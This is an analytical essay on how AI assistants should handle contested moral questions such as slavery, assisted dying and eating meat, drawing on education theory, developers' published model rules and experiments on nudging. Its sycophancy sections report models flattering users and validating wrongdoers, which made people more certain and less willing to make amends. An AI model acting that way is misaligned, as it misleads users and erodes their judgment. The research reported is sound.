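Users choose their AI assistant, but most don't know which way it leans on abortion or meat. Voters didn't elect the company that makes it and can't remove it. Competition protects users a little from unwanted steering. Sunstein and Thaler expect a cafeteria with healthy but terrible food to lose its customers, yet they admit that its director still has plenty of room to steer customers whose preferences are not well formed. Similarly, a user with no view on embryo selection won't switch assistants over an answer about it.

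Tailoring answers to each user would make outside oversight harder because, as Koralus points out, people who each receive a different nudge have no shared experience to complain about together. Setting one standard centrally is also risky, because outside groups could exploit it. Agencies already sell services to get their clients mentioned in ChatGPT's answers, and a campaign group could try to influence its moral answers in the same way.

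A company may set a default, since someone has to, but none of the arguments for nudging justifies choosing a side on a contested question for people who didn't ask for its opinion. At a minimum, the company should publish what its assistant does by default on such questions, let outsiders verify this, and let users change it. If users could choose between a verdict, a survey of views and a series of questions, they would be closer to Bovens's case of people who nudge themselves. But research on defaults suggests that many users would never open the settings menu, so the company would still be deciding for them.

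## Which moral questions call for an even-handed answer

If someone asks an assistant whether slavery was wrong, a balanced survey of the arguments would be a bad answer, because it would suggest that the question is still open. The same kind of survey seems fair for assisted dying. A company that wants its assistant to stay neutral on contested moral questions therefore needs a way to tell which questions are contested.

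Schools faced this problem long before AI companies did. Philosophers of education call teaching directive when the teacher presents one view as correct, and nondirective when the teacher sets out several views and stays neutral. An assistant's verdict is like directive teaching, and its even-handed answer is like nondirective teaching. The comparison is imperfect because pupils are children who have to attend, while many people who ask an assistant about eating meat are adults who can leave the conversation. But the debate about teaching has produced three criteria for choosing between the two approaches that an AI company could also use.

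### Three criteria from the classroom

Under the behavioural criterion, a question is contested if people in fact disagree about it, which a company could check with an opinion poll. But people disagree about nearly everything. A few deny that the Holocaust happened, and that doesn't make it an open question. Requiring a minimum number of dissenters would exclude such cases, but any minimum is arbitrary, and the result depends on who is polled. A poll of white Virginians in 1800, for example, would not have found agreement that slavery was wrong.

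Under the epistemic criterion, which the philosopher Robert Dearden proposed in 1981, a matter is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without being contrary to reason. The test is the strength of the arguments, not how many people hold each view. Michael Hand defended the criterion in a 2008 article. He had already applied it to homosexuality, arguing that schools should teach that homosexuality is morally acceptable because the arguments against it fail, however many people still believe them. In *When to Teach for Belief*, Tillson (2017) defends the criterion for what he calls momentous propositions, roughly those it matters a great deal to get right, but rejects two of Hand's main arguments for it. In *Revisited*, Hand surveys the objections to his 2008 article and answers one of them at length.

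The main difficulty is that somebody has to decide what is contrary to reason. People on both sides of a moral dispute tend to think reason supports them, and someone who finds the case for abortion rights overwhelming may sincerely classify abortion as a settled question. A company could then present its own moral opinions while believing it was only applying a neutral test.

Under the public-values criterion, schools in a liberal society may teach the values its institutions depend on, such as equal freedom and tolerance, but should stay neutral on moral questions that those values don't settle. Applying the criterion doesn't require deciding who has the better argument, so a teacher can condemn slavery without claiming to have the right theory of ethics.

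Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, criticises a closely related view, public reason liberalism, which limits what schools teach to what politically reasonable citizens could accept. He argues that it either has absurd consequences or must undermine itself to avoid them. A citizen might, for example, respect everyone's rights but reject evolution on religious grounds. If her objection counts, biology teachers have to stay neutral about evolution. If it doesn't, evidence is overriding what a reasonable citizen accepts, and the view is relying on the epistemic criterion after all. An assistant has a further problem, because it serves people in many countries, not all of them liberal societies.

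### Slavery, assisted dying and meat

The three criteria agree about slavery but not about everything else.

| Question | Behavioural | Epistemic | Public values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was slavery wrong? | Settled, unless a handful of dissenters is enough | Settled | Settled |
| Is assisted dying wrong? | Contested | Contested | Contested as a personal choice, less clearly so as a matter of law |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | Contested, though most people eat it | Depends on how strong one thinks the arguments are | Contested |

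On assisted dying, a person who considers the evidence and reasons well can put great weight on control over one's own death, or on the danger that sick people will feel pressure to die. The public-values criterion is harder to apply. In 1997, six well-known philosophers, including John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, told the US Supreme Court that the freedom to make deeply personal decisions includes a right to assistance in dying. The court unanimously declined to recognise such a right. If the philosophers were correct, liberal values settle whether assisted dying should be legal, but not whether choosing it is wrong. An assistant would then have to treat these as separate questions, which users often conflate.

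The criteria differ most on eating meat. If the argument from animal suffering against factory farming is as strong as its defenders think, the epistemic criterion calls for a verdict that most users would reject. If the argument is weaker, the criterion calls for a survey of views. So nobody can apply it to meat without first judging the argument. The public-values criterion gives an easier answer, because liberal values mainly concern how citizens treat one another and animals aren't citizens. But that answer assumes a position on whether animals have claims on us, which is what people disagree about, and defenders of slavery also had a narrow idea of whose claims counted.

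A moral question can contain several smaller ones, some settled and some disputed. Pigs can feel pain, and hardly anyone thinks it acceptable to torture them for fun. But people disagree about how much a pig's suffering weighs against a person's enjoyment, livelihood or tradition. An assistant can state the settled parts plainly and stay neutral on the rest.

A cautious company could let its assistant give a verdict only if a question is settled under both the epistemic criterion and the public-values criterion. The assistant would then give a verdict on slavery but only survey the arguments about assisted dying and eating meat. The public-values criterion would make it harder for the company to mistake its own opinions for what reason requires. The drawback is that the assistant would be slow to recognise a moral truth that existing institutions reject. In 1800, for example, it would have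 surveyed the arguments about slavery without giving a verdict.

### False balance

An even-handed answer can mislead people when the question doesn't call for one, even if every sentence in the answer is true. Journalists call this false balance, and the usual example is a climate report that quotes one scientist and one denier.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether people can correct for false balance when they know exactly how many experts on a panel took each side. The experts were film critics in some studies and economists judging policy statements in others. A control group saw only a table of the counts. A second group saw the table and two comments, one from an expert on each side, along with an explanation of how Koehler had selected them. Participants judged how far the experts agreed, rather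 than giving their own opinion of the film or policy.

The comments led people to see less agreement among the experts overall, and to distinguish less clearly in their ratings between issues on which the experts largely agreed and issues on which they were split. People were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that the comments made people about one-third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

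Koehler did not test why this happens, but he suggests several causes. One is that people don't adjust enough for how an example was chosen. In an older experiment, participants watched an interview with a prison guard and drew conclusions about guards in general, even when they knew that this guard was unusually cruel. Another possible cause is that people who read two opposing comments infer that there are two camps, which pulls their estimates towards an even split.

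Research on this is not entirely consistent. Koehler cites experiments in which balanced articles about vaccines and autism made readers think experts were more divided and less certain, but also two other studies with mixed results. Northwestern University describes experiments on climate change in which stating the consensus reduced the weight readers gave to deniers. That is compatible with Koehler's result, because a consensus statement could undo some, but not all, of the damage done by a contrary quotation.

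An assistant that gave one paragraph to each side of the slavery question would probably have a similar effect, and adding "nearly everyone now rejects this view" might not fully undo it. But none of these experiments used a moral question, and they measured people's beliefs about experts, not about the subject itself. Whether the results carry over to ethics depends on whether anyone's agreement about ethics deserves the same kind of attention as the experts' agreement.

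### Whether ethics has experts

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, for their views on many questions. About 82% of those who answered thought that abortion in the first three months is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 13% thought it impermissible. About 48% accepted eating meat, while 27% favoured vegetarianism and 18% veganism. So philosophers are about evenly split on eating meat, but they lean heavily towards permitting early abortion, an issue that divides the public in many countries.

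There are reasons to hesitate about having an assistant tell users that experts largely agree about early abortion, as the rules for reporting on climate science would require. Philosophers lack the independent check that climate scientists have, which was McGrath's point about weather forecasters. They do know the arguments better, but even ethics professors were influenced by the order in which they judged the boxcar cases.

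Philosophers' agreement may also reflect who enters the profession. About two thirds of the respondents accepted or leaned towards atheism, a far larger share than in most populations, and religious people are more likely to oppose abortion. A Catholic user may therefore learn as much about the profession as about abortion from the 82% figure.

When many philosophers who know the arguments well still defend opposite views, as they do about eating meat, that is good evidence that reasonable people can disagree. A large majority is weaker evidence that a question is settled, because people with similar backgrounds can make the same mistake. An assistant could report the survey to anyone who wants to know what philosophers think, but it shouldn't use the figures alone to decide which questions get a verdict.

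### What developers have written

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its version of 27 October 2025, tells models to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by presenting laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance. Violations of fundamental human rights are an exception, so a model should clearly state that genocide and slavery are wrong. The *Model Spec* also rules out "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. For example, a model asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should simply answer yes.

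These rules mix the three criteria. The exception for human rights resembles the public-values criterion, and the one for questions without a valid opposing view is epistemic. OpenAI also wants each view to get attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it, which brings in the behavioural criterion. All of these rules lead to the same answer about slavery. The human-rights exception doesn't cover animals, so it can't settle the question of meat. One of OpenAI's examples suggests how it would treat such a question. A user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, and OpenAI rejects a reply that favours adoption on ethical grounds, because the moralistic tone might alienate people with good reasons to use a breeder.

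What happens when the user presses depends on the kind of pressure:

- If the user asks what the model believes about affirmative action, it may say that it has no opinion and offer to present several, or call the topic complex and summarise both sides.
- If the user insists that it pick a side, it should point out that its response doesn't necessarily reflect the developer's view. In OpenAI's example, the user claims to face punishment otherwise, and the model flips an imaginary coin and lands on "YES".
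- If the user asks for an argument for one side, it should generally write one.
- If the user demands a yes or no on whether to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, it should answer yes.

The coin makes clear that the model isn't endorsing anything, at least to someone who reads the whole sentence. Refusing to discuss a polarising topic is not acceptable. OpenAI regards refusal as an agenda of its own, since it implicitly endorses the status quo.

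Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can instruct them to take a side, for example by opposing affirmative action, and OpenAI accepts that the end user may not know about the instruction. But in ChatGPT itself, OpenAI doesn't want third-party customisation to introduce biases that could stop users from forming informed opinions.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), an objective approach remains a strong default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. So a user who mentions being vegetarian shouldn't get a different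 answer about meat unless she asks for one.

The new version also deals with users who might change their minds on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages that allow the model to raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but not to treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. The model therefore can't justify a verdict by predicting that the user would come to agree with it. But it still chooses which consequences to raise, which can steer people just as a tutor's choice of questions can.

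Anthropic calls its constitution for Claude the final authority on its vision for the model. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political and moral topics and, by default, to keep its opinions on hot-button issues such as abortion to itself, as most professionals do when they deal with the public. When a user presses, Claude may openly decline to give a view, but Anthropic treats a deliberately vague answer, given to avoid controversy or placate someone, as a failure of honesty. Businesses that use Claude can change some of these defaults, for instance to have it write one-sided material for debate practice.

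Rules for other assistants can differ on what a user may demand. In July 2025, xAI's published system prompts for Grok allowed the model to ignore a user's restrictions if the user asked a subjective political question and tried to force a certain format or a partisan reply. In the nuclear war example, by contrast, OpenAI's model has to give the one-word answer.

Written rules are a poor guide to what a model will do. In the audit of political positions described earlier, Claude nearly always declined to take a position on abortion, which fits Anthropic's rule, but GPT seldom declined. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Anthropic says it publishes its constitution partly because Claude may not always follow it, so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours Anthropic intended.

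Critics have found fault with the rules themselves. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec close to the old one in philosophy and in practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The 2025 version's example about whether tall athletes may play sports has the same defect, because its obvious answer doesn't teach a model how to handle a question about meat. *Chatgpt ethics specs humanism* argues that the question in the nuclear war example tempts people to name situations in which cruelty is acceptable, and that the right response is to refuse it. OpenAI's example leaves no room for a refusal, which would neither give a verdict nor survey different views.

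Members of the public agree with OpenAI more than these critics do. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people to rank possible replies and compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on objectivity as a principle, but political content was one of the areas where disagreements clustered. People may therefore want objective answers but disagree about which answers are objective.

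### How laboratories test for even-handedness

Both companies have tested their models on political topics, many of which are also moral ones. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to politically slanted and emotionally charged. It scored the replies on five kinds of bias:

- expressing a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side better than the other
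- amplifying the user's charged language
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. The most common failings were personal opinions, uneven coverage and escalation. OpenAI also reported that its GPT-5 models had about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies showed any political bias. The second figure is low partly because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics.

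The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* points out that OpenAI never defines bias. It argues that OpenAI's test mainly checks whether the model behaves as if it had opinions, inflames the user or covers a topic one-sidedly. These checks are reasonable, but a model could pass them all and still put the same side first every time.

Anthropic's test from November 2025 uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might ask for one essay in favour of legal abortion and one against it. A Claude model grades whether the two replies show the same depth and quality. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models are now old, and their scores are too close to show much difference between them.

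The paired design reveals bias that a reader of one reply would miss, such as a full essay for one side and a reluctantly worded paragraph for the other. It can't show whether a topic deserved equal treatment, since a model that wrote equally good essays for and against slavery would get full marks on that pair. The score measures how evenly a model treats sides that Anthropic has already chosen, mostly those of American politics.

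Political pressure can also affect which views are treated as sides of a question. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI". The Decoder describes the effort as moving Claude into line with current US political demands. A company can have a political motive and still improve its model. But if the government influences which views count as a side, a question could come to be treated as contested or settled after an election without any change in the arguments.

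The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a measure that takes the judgment away from the company. Researchers would survey people on each side of an issue and ask whether an answer represents their view fairly. The best answer is the one with the highest approval that all sides can reach together. In symbols, if a(s) is the share of side s that calls an answer fair, then

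neutrality of an answer = the smallest a(s) among all the sides

and the assistant should give the answer with the highest neutrality. Here is an invented example with three answers about assisted dying.

| Answer | Supporters who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| C | 62% | 64% | 62% |

Answer A gets the highest approval from any one side, but B does better on this test because neither side feels badly treated. The test would also detect a slanted survey, since people on the disfavored side would notice the slant.

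The proposal acknowledges that the method won't always give an ideal result, and presents it as a democratic default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge. The method also can't help decide which questions are contested, because researchers must choose the sides before they can survey them. To apply it to slavery, they would have to find people who still defend slavery and ask whether the answer was fair to them.

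## Ways to present a contested view, and what each does to the user

An assistant asked "Is it wrong to eat meat?" has more options than giving a verdict or surveying the arguments, and research on defaults suggests a way to compare them. Sunstein considers three designs: one default for everybody, a default fitted to each person, and active choosing. He compares them by how much effort they demand and how often people end up with something they wouldn't have chosen if well informed.

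By that test, a single default for everybody works best when a matter is confusing, people would rather not choose, and they don't differ in ways that matter. Active choosing works best when the matter is familiar, people want to choose, they differ, and whoever would set the default lacks information or can't be trusted. The question about meat fits the conditions for active choosing fairly well. Embryo selection fits them less well, because most people have never thought about it, and Sunstein warns that active choosing can increase mistakes in unfamiliar areas.

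Sunstein is most enthusiastic about personalised defaults, provided they are accurate and their designers are trustworthy. They save people the effort of choosing and still allow for differences between people. On moral questions, though, a personalised default can amount to agreeing with the user.

### Six replies to one question

The table describes six replies and how each would probably affect the user. Apparently nobody has compared all six in one experiment, so the last three columns are predictions based on research on defaults, anchors and "I don't know" answers.

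| Reply | Endorsement | Anchoring | Suspended judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict:** "Yes. Farmed animals suffer greatly, and most of us could eat something else." | Strong, for one side | Towards the verdict | Rarer |
| **Verdict with the best opposing view:** "I think so, because of the suffering. The best reply is that an animal with a good life and a painless death hasn't been wronged." | Weaker, for one side | Towards the verdict, with a counterweight | Somewhat rarer |
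| **Even-handed survey:** "Critics point to the suffering. Defenders say that human interests come first, or that good farming wrongs no animal." | None for either side, perhaps some for staying undecided | Slight, towards the side that comes first | As common or commoner |
| **Asking first:** "What do you think yourself, and how sure are you? Then I'll go through the arguments." | None yet | Towards the user's own statement | Rarer, if users feel they must pick a side |
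| **Questions only:** "Does it matter how the animal lived? Would you say the same about a dog?" | Hidden in the choice of questions | Towards whatever the questions bring to mind | Could go either way |
| **Declining:** "That's a personal decision, and I don't give opinions on it." | Perhaps for the idea that there is nothing to discuss | Little or none | Unchanged |

### Verdicts

A plain verdict takes the least effort for the user, who can read it in seconds and has nothing to work out. But a user who simply accepts it won't understand why it is right, if it is. It is also the most studied form, since most experiments on moral advice tested a recommendation for one side.

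An assistant's verdict probably influences some users more than others. Sunstein describes a British savings plan that enrolled employees at an unusually high contribution rate, 12% of their income before tax. Only about a quarter were still paying that rate a year later, and people with lower incomes were more likely to stay at it. One of his explanations is that they had less confidence in their own judgment. If verdicts work similarly, most readers would reject an extreme one, such as "Eating meat is murder", and those who accepted it would tend to be the people who trust their own judgment least.

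Adding the best opposing view after a verdict should weaken the verdict's influence on the user. Many people in Tamura and colleagues' study switched sides after reading a counterargument, and the military cadets often went back to their original position when they received the opposite advice. But both groups received the opposing view on its own, not in a sentence after a verdict. The extra sentence takes little time to read, and it gives the user something to ask about next.

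### An even-handed survey, and what a change of opinion means

The experiment in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the survey. The researchers asked 83 students whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, and had each one discuss the question for five to ten rounds with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. A balanced version gave one argument for and one against whatever the student said, an opposing version always disagreed, and a reinforcing version always agreed.

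| Chatbot | Students who changed their opinion | Average trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 31% (9 of 29) | 5.49 |
| Opposing | 59% (16 of 27) | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing | 33% (9 of 27) | 5.17 |

The opposing and balanced chatbots differed by 0.58 on the arcsine scale, but with groups this small the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.10. The difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots was not statistically significant.

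The middle column doesn't reliably rank the chatbots by how badly they manipulated people, because the study had no group without a chatbot. A third of the students changed their opinion even after talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything they said. Many of them had probably not thought much about the question and might have answered differently the second time anyway. Song and colleagues also counted a move from "agree" to "not sure" as a change, but a student who becomes unsure about a question with good arguments on both sides may have learned something.

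People change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones, so a change of opinion is not by itself evidence of harm. Students who talked with the opposing chatbot often praised its logic. Someone whose opinion stays the same may still be worse off if an assistant has made them surer of a mistake. To detect harm, researchers would have to check whether people can explain their new view and whether it holds up against a good objection.

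At the start, 42 students agreed with the statement and 37 disagreed, so the opposing chatbot pushed similar numbers of students in each direction, and their changes could largely cancel out.

Participants trusted the balanced chatbot most, though the reinforcing one came close. This is mildly encouraging for even-handed surveys, but Song and colleagues chose a fairly abstract topic that few people tie their identity to, and they warn that the results may not hold for more divisive ones. The main drawback of a survey is that users who wanted an answer have more to read and still have to weigh the views and reach one themselves.

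### Asking for the user's view first

People who have already stated a judgment usually move only part of the way towards advice, so asking users for their view first should limit how far the assistant's answer sways them. Asking first is the closest a conversation comes to Sunstein's active choosing.

*Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021) reviews 61 studies of defaults. In one, people used a mock government website to choose between kinds of identity card. When they had to choose without a default, 46% picked the electronic card. About three quarters picked it when the page either preselected it or mentioned that 77% of people had opted for one, and 87% did when the page did both. An assistant does something similar when it gives a verdict and adds that most people agree. Asking the user a neutral question first avoids both influences.

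The wording of a question can still steer the user. Sunstein describes an experiment that required people to say whether they would get a flu vaccination. More said yes when the "no" option was worded as a decision to risk illness and give up a $50 saving. An assistant that asks "Are you comfortable eating meat, given how the animals live?" changes the options in a similar way. Sunstein says that as a choice becomes less neutral in this way, it starts to resemble a default.

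Asking users for their view first adds an exchange to the conversation. People who have no view may also make one up to answer the question and then defend it. For those who would rather not choose, Sunstein sees considerable appeal in a compromise he calls simplified active choosing, which lets people either choose or accept a default. An assistant could ask, "Would you like to start with your own view, or shall I set out the main arguments?"

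The bigger danger is that, once the user has said what they think, the assistant can tailor its answer to agree with them.

### An answer fitted to the user

Researchers call an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a harmless example: an assistant will probably say yes both to someone who asks whether films are getting longer and to someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. Each user therefore gets a personalised default that repeats their own opinion.

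In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that eleven models approved of what users had done or planned 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum for everyday moral disputes. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, even though the community had judged all of the posters to be in the wrong.

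Three experiments then tested the effect on 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the community's criticism. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat. The table shows how much the approving replies changed people's ratings on seven-point scales, compared with the critical or less agreeable replies.

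| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to apologise or put things right |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's stated source varied (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 |

These results compare two kinds of advice, without a group that received none, so some of the effect may come from criticism making people humbler. The third result matters most because one conversation made a difference even though the participants knew the other person and had already lived through the quarrel.

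People also rated the agreeable assistant's replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on users' ratings will therefore tend to make it more agreeable unless the company takes steps to prevent this.

In the preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for a reason why people became less willing to make amends. They found that the agreeable assistant mentioned the other person less often and considered their point of view less. They also point out that a reply can imply approval without stating it. If a user asks how to carry out a plan, a list of helpful tips implies that the plan is fine.

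*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political questions with 3,285 people and four models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants stated their support for a policy such as gun control and how certain they were, then talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their view, one instructed to challenge it, or one given no special instructions. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* adds that the second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The validating chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them.

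Giving each user the opposite side doesn't reliably solve the problem. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* reports that Rathje and colleagues' disagreeing chatbots made people enjoy the conversation less without making their views less extreme. That seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' results, but people hold firmer views on gun control than on economic growth and the environment. The two teams also measured different things, and a person can become unsure which side to take without having been extreme to begin with.

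Some of Sunstein's reservations about personalised defaults apply here. *Affording Choice*, a review of his work in the New Rambler Review, notes that he prefers active choice where people benefit from variety, because a default based on past choices gives them more of the same. Personalised defaults are also harder to leave. In a study of retirement investments that Lemken reviews, 60% of people kept a default that matched their age, compared with 42% who kept a general one. An investor's age is a reason to choose a different fund, but a user's opinion of meat is not evidence about whether eating it is wrong. An assistant that asks for the user's view should therefore use it to decide what to explain, without changing its conclusions.

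### Questions only

An assistant that only asks questions seems to leave the most to the user. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British company that tests public policies, tried this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (BIT, 2025) describes four groups. The first had no AI, and the others used a version of Google's Gemini called Pip. The second could consult Pip if they liked, and the third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth had to do the same, but their Pip was instructed to withhold answers and ask open questions, such as how the problem would look from another person's point of view.

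One task used the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem, in an order that varied from person to person. The last column below, calculated from BIT's regression, shows how many more people approved of switching than of pushing.

| Group | Finished the study | Median time | Gap between switching and pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 94% | 5 min 59 s | 71 points |
| Optional assistant | 83% | 7 min 20 s | 66 points |
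| Required assistant | 70% | 9 min 49 s | 67 points |
| Required assistant, questions only | 65% | 9 min 48 s | 56 points |

Only the questioning assistant clearly narrowed the gap. BIT suggests that this assistant led people to notice what the two cases have in common and so judge them more consistently. However, the regression uses only one answer per person, so it seems to compare people who saw the push case first with people who saw the switch case first. If so, the two groups' answers moved closer together, but we don't know whether any individual became more consistent.

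Nearly all of the change was in judgments of the push, where acceptance was about 13 points higher with an assistant than without one. Whether that is an improvement depends on one's moral theory, since, as BIT notes, a Kantian has a reason to treat the two cases differently. So an assistant instructed to take no side still made one contested answer more popular.

Dropout makes these results less certain. Those who finished were younger on average and more likely to have above-average incomes. BIT calculates that if the people who left would have answered in the way least favorable to its findings, some results could shrink substantially or even reverse, including those on the trolley problem. The ordinary version lost almost as many people as the questioning one, so most of the dropout came from having to use an assistant and wait for its replies. In daily life, impatient users can switch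 to an assistant that answers.

The questioning assistant also made no clear difference to anchoring. BIT showed people a random number, either 100 or 50,000, before asking how many babies are born in the United States each day. The higher number raised the median estimate by about 24,000 among people without AI, but by only about 2,000 among those who had to consult the ordinary assistant. The ordinary assistant probably helped because it could supply a number close to the true figure of about 9,900. It has no such figure for a contested moral question, and its verdict would act as another anchor.

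Even a helpful assistant can recognise a bias and still let it affect its answer. In a task about magazine subscriptions, BIT included a pointless option that made an expensive one look like a bargain. The ordinary assistant could identify the trick and then recommend the expensive subscription anyway, because it was better than the pointless one. A verdict that mentions the best opposing view could fail in the same way, if the assistant states the objection but doesn't take it into account.

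#### Steering through the questions

Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, argues that AI assistants increasingly get their power from the questions they ask. An assistant helping someone find a restaurant might ask whether they prefer meat or fish, then whether they want somewhere elegant, then how much they will spend. Each question is reasonable, but together they determine which restaurants come up. This is harmless if the assistant's aims match the user's, and less so if the company behind it earns money from advertisements or longer conversations.

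Banchio's argument comes from economic theory, not from an experiment on users. He and his colleagues find that an assistant's power to steer users is limited, because users still evaluate the options and can reject them. An assistant that doesn't know what users want and always steers in the same way will fail with many of them, like a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish. It does better if it randomizes the order of its questions. Banchio presents this as a way to be effective, but it could also make an assistant fairer, since the same first question would no longer steer every user the same way.

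The limit he describes is weaker in ethics. Diners find out whether they like the food, but a person led to a moral view by an assistant's five well-chosen questions has no comparable way to test it.

### Declining

A refusal should have the least effect on what the user thinks about meat, because it gives them no view to copy and no argument to weigh. This is a guess, since none of the moral-advice experiments included a group that asked for advice and was refused.

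When an assistant declines to give a view, some users lose more than others. Sunstein quotes the economist Esther Duflo's observation that richer people need to take less responsibility for their lives because others have already made many decisions for them, and made them well. Similarly, a user with thoughtful friends may lose little when an assistant declines, while one who has nobody else to ask may go without help or accept the first verdict they find elsewhere.

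### Whether telling people helps

If any first answer can steer people, an obvious remedy is to tell them so, but this may not reduce the effect. The evidence on defaults mostly suggests that disclosure doesn't weaken them, although Bovens thought that nudges work best when people are unaware of them.

In an experiment by Bruns and colleagues that Lemken reviews, people could give money to a climate protection fund. They gave €1.82 on average without a default amount and €2.95 when the form suggested €8 by default. People who were also told that the default might influence their decision, or that its purpose was to encourage higher contributions, gave about €3. Lemken found only four studies that compared disclosed and undisclosed defaults, and most reported similar effects for both. He adds that disclosure may change who goes along with the default even when the total stays the same, for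 instance by putting off people who dislike being steered and winning over people who share the aim.

Telling people that advice comes from an AI doesn't seem to protect them either. In the second of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the reply influenced participants who believed a person had written it about as much as those who knew it came from an AI. But flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, so a notice that an assistant tries to be neutral could make its mistakes more persuasive.

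Participants in these studies were never told which way an assistant leans on a moral question. A warning such as "This assistant tends to favour vegetarian answers" is more useful than "AI can make mistakes", because users can act on it, for example by asking for the other side. Removing the lean would still be much better than warning users about it.

### Offering more on request

An assistant can also give a short answer and offer more, for example by ending with "Would you like to hear the main objections?" This only helps users who say yes, and those who most need to hear an objection may be the least likely to want one.

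Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, tested something close to this. Participants decided what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident, saw what an AI decided, and could then open an explanation. The accident endangered pedestrians for some participants and only property for others. The table shows how many opened the explanation in each of her two experiments.

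| Type of accident | AI's decision | First experiment (393 people) | Second experiment (492 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at risk | Same as the participant's | 88% | 85% |
| Pedestrians at risk | Different | 77% | 87% |
| Property at risk | Same as the participant's | 84% | 79% |
| Property at risk | Different | 91% | 91% |

In the first experiment, people seemed to avoid explanations of moral decisions they disagreed with. But only 50 people disagreed, and the pattern disappeared in the second experiment, where Hüholt kept the numbers of agreeing and disagreeing participants roughly equal. So the evidence doesn't show that people generally refuse to look at moral reasoning that conflicts with their own.

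People opened the explanation more often if they said they wanted an accurate understanding of the situation, and less often if they were more concerned with defending their own decision. The second tendency looked stronger when the AI had disagreed with them, though that difference could be due to chance.

Uptake in ordinary use is probably much lower than 85%. Hüholt made everyone wait 90 seconds whether they opened the explanation or not, so reading it took no extra time. Small obstacles can have a large effect. In a laboratory experiment that Lemken describes, 34% of people kept a default that donated all their money when opting out took no effort, and 59% kept it when they had to solve small puzzles to opt out. Typing "yes" is easier than solving a puzzle, but reading three more paragraphs may not be. An assistant should therefore include the strongest objection in the answer itself,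 and leave only the details for people who ask.

### Matching the form to the request

When someone asks whether eating meat is wrong and gives no hint of why they want to know, the short, even-handed survey is the safest of the six approaches. It gives them something to think about without requiring them to state a view first. Other requests reveal more about what the person needs.

**Advice on the user's own decision.** Suppose Tom is planning his wedding and wonders whether to serve meat, because his sister is vegan and his parents would be disappointed without a roast. Tom has information that the assistant lacks, which is Sunstein's main reason for active choosing. The assistant should ask a question or two about what matters to him, and then it can recommend something, such as a vegan main course with meat as an option. The recommendation rests on Tom's priorities, so it needn't settle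 whether eating meat is wrong. The assistant should also describe how the decision would look to his sister and parents, since Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable assistants tend to leave the other person out. For small decisions, a quick suggestion without questions is often enough.

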